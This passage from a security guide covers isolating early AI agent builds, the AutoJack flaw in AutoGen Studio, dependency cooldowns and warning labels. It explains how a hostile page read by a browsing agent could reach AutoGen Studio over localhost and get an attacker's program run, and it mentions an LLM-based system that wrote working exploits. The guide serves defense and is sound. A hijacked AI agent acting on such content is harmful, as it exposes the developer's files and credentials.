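Isolation limits what an attacker can reach through an undiscovered flaw. It should be in place before installation, because building a Python package can run code from that package. The "isolated" build environment in pip separates only Python dependencies (Nesbitt, 2026, *Unfinished Work in Package Security*), so the build code still has all of the user's permissions. According to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026), npm 12 skips installation scripts unless the user approves them, so a JavaScript framework built from source may need explicit approval.

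The common forms of isolation, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Isolation | What it protects | What a hijacked agent could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate low-privilege account | The developer's private files and saved logins | Services on localhost, files open to all users, the local network |
| Container | Files outside the container, other programs and usually the computer's localhost | Shared folders, the network, the operating system's kernel |
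| Virtual machine | The computer's own files and kernel | Shared folders, possibly the clipboard, the network |

In all three cases, the agent can also use any credentials the developer gave it and send them to an outside server. The agent should therefore have its own model key with a spending limit, and test accounts instead of real ones.

The protection a separate account gives depends on which program runs under it. In AutoJack, AutoGen Studio started the attacker's program, so running AutoGen Studio under a limited account would have limited that program too. Limiting only the browsing agent would not have helped, because the page could still have reached AutoGen Studio through localhost, and the attacker's program would have run with the developer's full permissions.

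A container packages a program with its own view of the files and network, but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the computer. A container normally has its own localhost, so a hostile page in a containerized browser could not use that address to reach AutoGen Studio running outside the container. This protection disappears if the developer gives the container the computer's network. Docker Desktop also provides a name, `host.docker.internal`, that lets programs in a container reach services on the computer. The developer should share only the project folder with the container, and never Docker's control socket, which a program could use to take over the computer.

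Microsoft encourages AutoGen Studio users to run their agents' code in Docker. That is good advice, but it would not have stopped AutoJack, because the command came from AutoGen Studio itself, outside the container.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so to get out, an attacker needs either a flaw in the virtualization software or something the developer has shared with the machine. For short experiments, Microsoft suggests Windows Sandbox, which discards everything when it closes, including any evidence of an attack. For longer work, it suggests Dev Box, its service for renting developer workstations in the cloud.

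Microsoft also advises against running AutoGen Studio on the same machine as an agent that browses untrusted pages or executes code. If both run in one virtual machine, AutoJack still works, but the attacker gets only that virtual machine. Running them in separate virtual machines, or in containers with separate networks, also prevents an untrusted page from reaching AutoGen Studio.

A separate account is probably enough for a tool that only reads files its user already trusts. An early build that browses the web or runs commands belongs in a container at least, and in a virtual machine if the computer holds credentials for publishing software or managing servers.

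### When a pre-release is flawed and no fixed package exists

When The Hacker News checked in June 2026, people who had installed either of AutoGen Studio's flawed dev builds had no fixed package to upgrade to. They could downgrade, build the fixed code or try to turn the feature off.

Downgrading is the best choice for anyone who doesn't need MCP. `pip install autogenstudio==0.4.2.2` installs the unaffected stable release. The user should first back up AutoGen Studio's data folder, because an older version may not read data saved by a newer one. Downgrading can also bring back flaws that later versions fixed, so it's worth checking the changelog.

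People who do need MCP have to build from commit b047730 or later. This takes more work than an upgrade, because the web interface needs a separate build with JavaScript tools. The build also includes every other change since July 2025, and they have to rebuild to get later fixes. After each build, they should check that the installed `mcp.py` contains the fix.

Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News mentions a setting that turns the feature off. Turning on login doesn't help, and neither does not using MCP, since the program accepts the connection anyway. A developer could delete the line in `app.py` that connects the MCP route, but the next installation would restore it.

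Microsoft's general advice includes putting AutoGen Studio behind a reverse proxy, a program that checks each request before passing it on. A proxy could block requests to the MCP path, but an agent on the same machine could bypass it by connecting directly to port 8081. The proxy therefore needs to be combined with isolation, and the fix is still needed.

Until one of these remedies is in place, the user should close AutoGen Studio whenever a browsing agent is running on the same machine.

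Waiting for a fixed AutoGen package is a poor plan. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft had put AutoGen into maintenance mode, with no new features, but said it would still get security patches. The AutoJack fix arguably met that promise because it reached the main branch, but it did little for people who had installed a package. The project's README recommends using Microsoft Agent Framework instead for new work.

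### Waiting before installing new versions

Many teams now wait a few days before they install any new version, a practice called a dependency cooldown. It protects against attackers who steal a maintainer's credentials and publish a malicious version of a popular package. Such versions tend to disappear quickly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 such attacks on npm and PyPI packages, whose 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait 40.

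The remaining release has no known removal time. The others stayed online for at most 2.5 days, so waiting three days would have worked as well as waiting seven. These attacks were publicly documented and many hit popular packages, so attacks on obscure packages may take longer to notice.

PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By PyPI's count, they had already been downloaded over 119,000 times, more than twice the figure Help Net Security reported. PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version instead of a pinned one, so a lock file would have protected many of those users even without a waiting period before installing.

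Recommended waits before updating a dependency vary. Dependabot's default for routine updates is three days, which GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* argues covers most short-lived attacks without holding updates back longer than necessary. Tassio (2026) analyzed detection times in GitHub's advisory database and recommends eight days for npm. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven days is the most popular choice among early adopters, used in 64.3% of configurations with a general delay.

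The fake torchtriton package affected PyTorch's nightly builds for about five days, so people who installed on the last two days would have needed a waiting period longer than three days to be protected.

The main drawback is that fixes also arrive late. Attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow servers within a day of the flaw appearing in GitHub's database. Writing an exploit has also become easier. tl;dr sec's *AI Auto Exploiting Vulnerabilities, GitHub RCE, Autonomous Cloud Hacking Agent* describes an automated system that used public descriptions and code changes to produce working exploits for 174 of 178 flaws already known to have been exploited. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

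Some tools that delay updates to new package versions exempt security fixes. Dependabot's default wait doesn't apply to security updates, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that Dependabot, Renovate and Hex can lift the wait when a security advisory applies.

These exceptions depend on an advisory, which may be published after the fix or not at all. GitHub added OpenClaw's temporary-file flaw to its database about six days after the fix reached npm, so a tool that relied on the database and had a seven-day wait could have delayed the fix for those six days. A fix in a dev build may never get an advisory, so people who run dev builds have to follow the project's changes themselves.

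These settings make pip and uv wait three days:

```
# uv.toml
exclude-newer = "P3D"

# pip.conf, for pip 26.1 or later
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

To install an urgent fix, the user can override the wait for a single command:

```
pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P0D --no-deps exampleagent==1.1.dev3
```

The `--no-deps` option stops the same command from fetching brand-new dependencies. If the fix needs a newer dependency, the user can add it by name.

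A waiting period for new package versions can fail without warning. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a set of development tools, installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The project required packages to be at least seven days old, but Nesbitt explains that its version of the installer pnpm was too old to recognize the setting and ignored it. A simple test is to request a package version published that day and check that the installer refuses it. Recent versions of pnpm wait one day by default, but they allow a newer release if no older one satisfies the request. According to Santos-Grueiro, setting the wait explicitly removes this exception.

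pip's wait depends on the upload date in the package index, so it doesn't apply to an early build installed directly from a repository, only to that build's dependencies. A wait can also lead pip to install a pre-release the user didn't intend to install. If a project's first stable release is a day old, a three-day wait hides it, and pip may choose an older beta because no stable version is available. The `--only-final` option prevents this.

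A short wait gives almost no protection against ordinary flaws. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that the median time from the first vulnerable npm release to a public record of the flaw was about 71 months. Some malware also escapes notice for years. According to *CHASE* (2026), a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times.

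Waiting might also become less effective as more people do it. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and there might have been fewer if everyone had waited. But security researchers also scan new packages without running them in real projects, and reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block of another malicious package, telnyx. Nobody seems to have measured how much detection depends on early users.

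For most teams, three days is a reasonable wait for routine updates. That wait shouldn't apply to a fix for a flaw that affects them, especially if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

### Whether people heed warning labels

A label such as "research prototype" mainly describes work the maintainers have not done, and it doesn't make the intended use safe. AutoJack threatened developers who used AutoGen Studio as intended, on their own computers, so a developer could have followed Microsoft's warning against production use and still been vulnerable.

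"Preview" is even less precise. For Gemini CLI, it means a build that should become the stable release within about a week. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft told AutoGen customers to plan their move to Microsoft Agent Framework while it was in "public preview", a label that suggests the software isn't finished.

Ray, an open-source system for running AI workloads across many computers, provides the best available evidence on whether people heed such warnings. Its maintainers say it is meant only for a "strictly-controlled network environment", so they dispute that CVE-2023-48022, which lets strangers run code on an exposed server, is a vulnerability. Oligo Security nevertheless counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when it first reported attacks in 2024.

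This is strong evidence that a written warning doesn't prevent widespread unsafe use. It is weaker evidence of how often people ignore warnings they have read, because Ray may have become more popular, the count leaves out servers that people secured properly, and some of the exposed servers may be decoys. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* suggests that some users missed the relevant documentation. It also reports that most static scanners did not flag the flaw because its CVE record was disputed. That dispute was based on the maintainers' warning, so the warning may have kept some users from getting a scanner alert.

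There is no comparable evidence for AutoGen Studio. Its download figures don't show whether people use it in production, and no published experiment seems to have compared how developers respond to labels such as "preview" and "research prototype".

A secure default setting works even if nobody reads the documentation. For example, OpenShift AI 3.0, Red Hat's platform for running AI software, automatically blocks other programs on the network from reaching a Ray cluster. Someone running an early build can get similar protection by using a container or virtual machine that blocks outside connections from the start.
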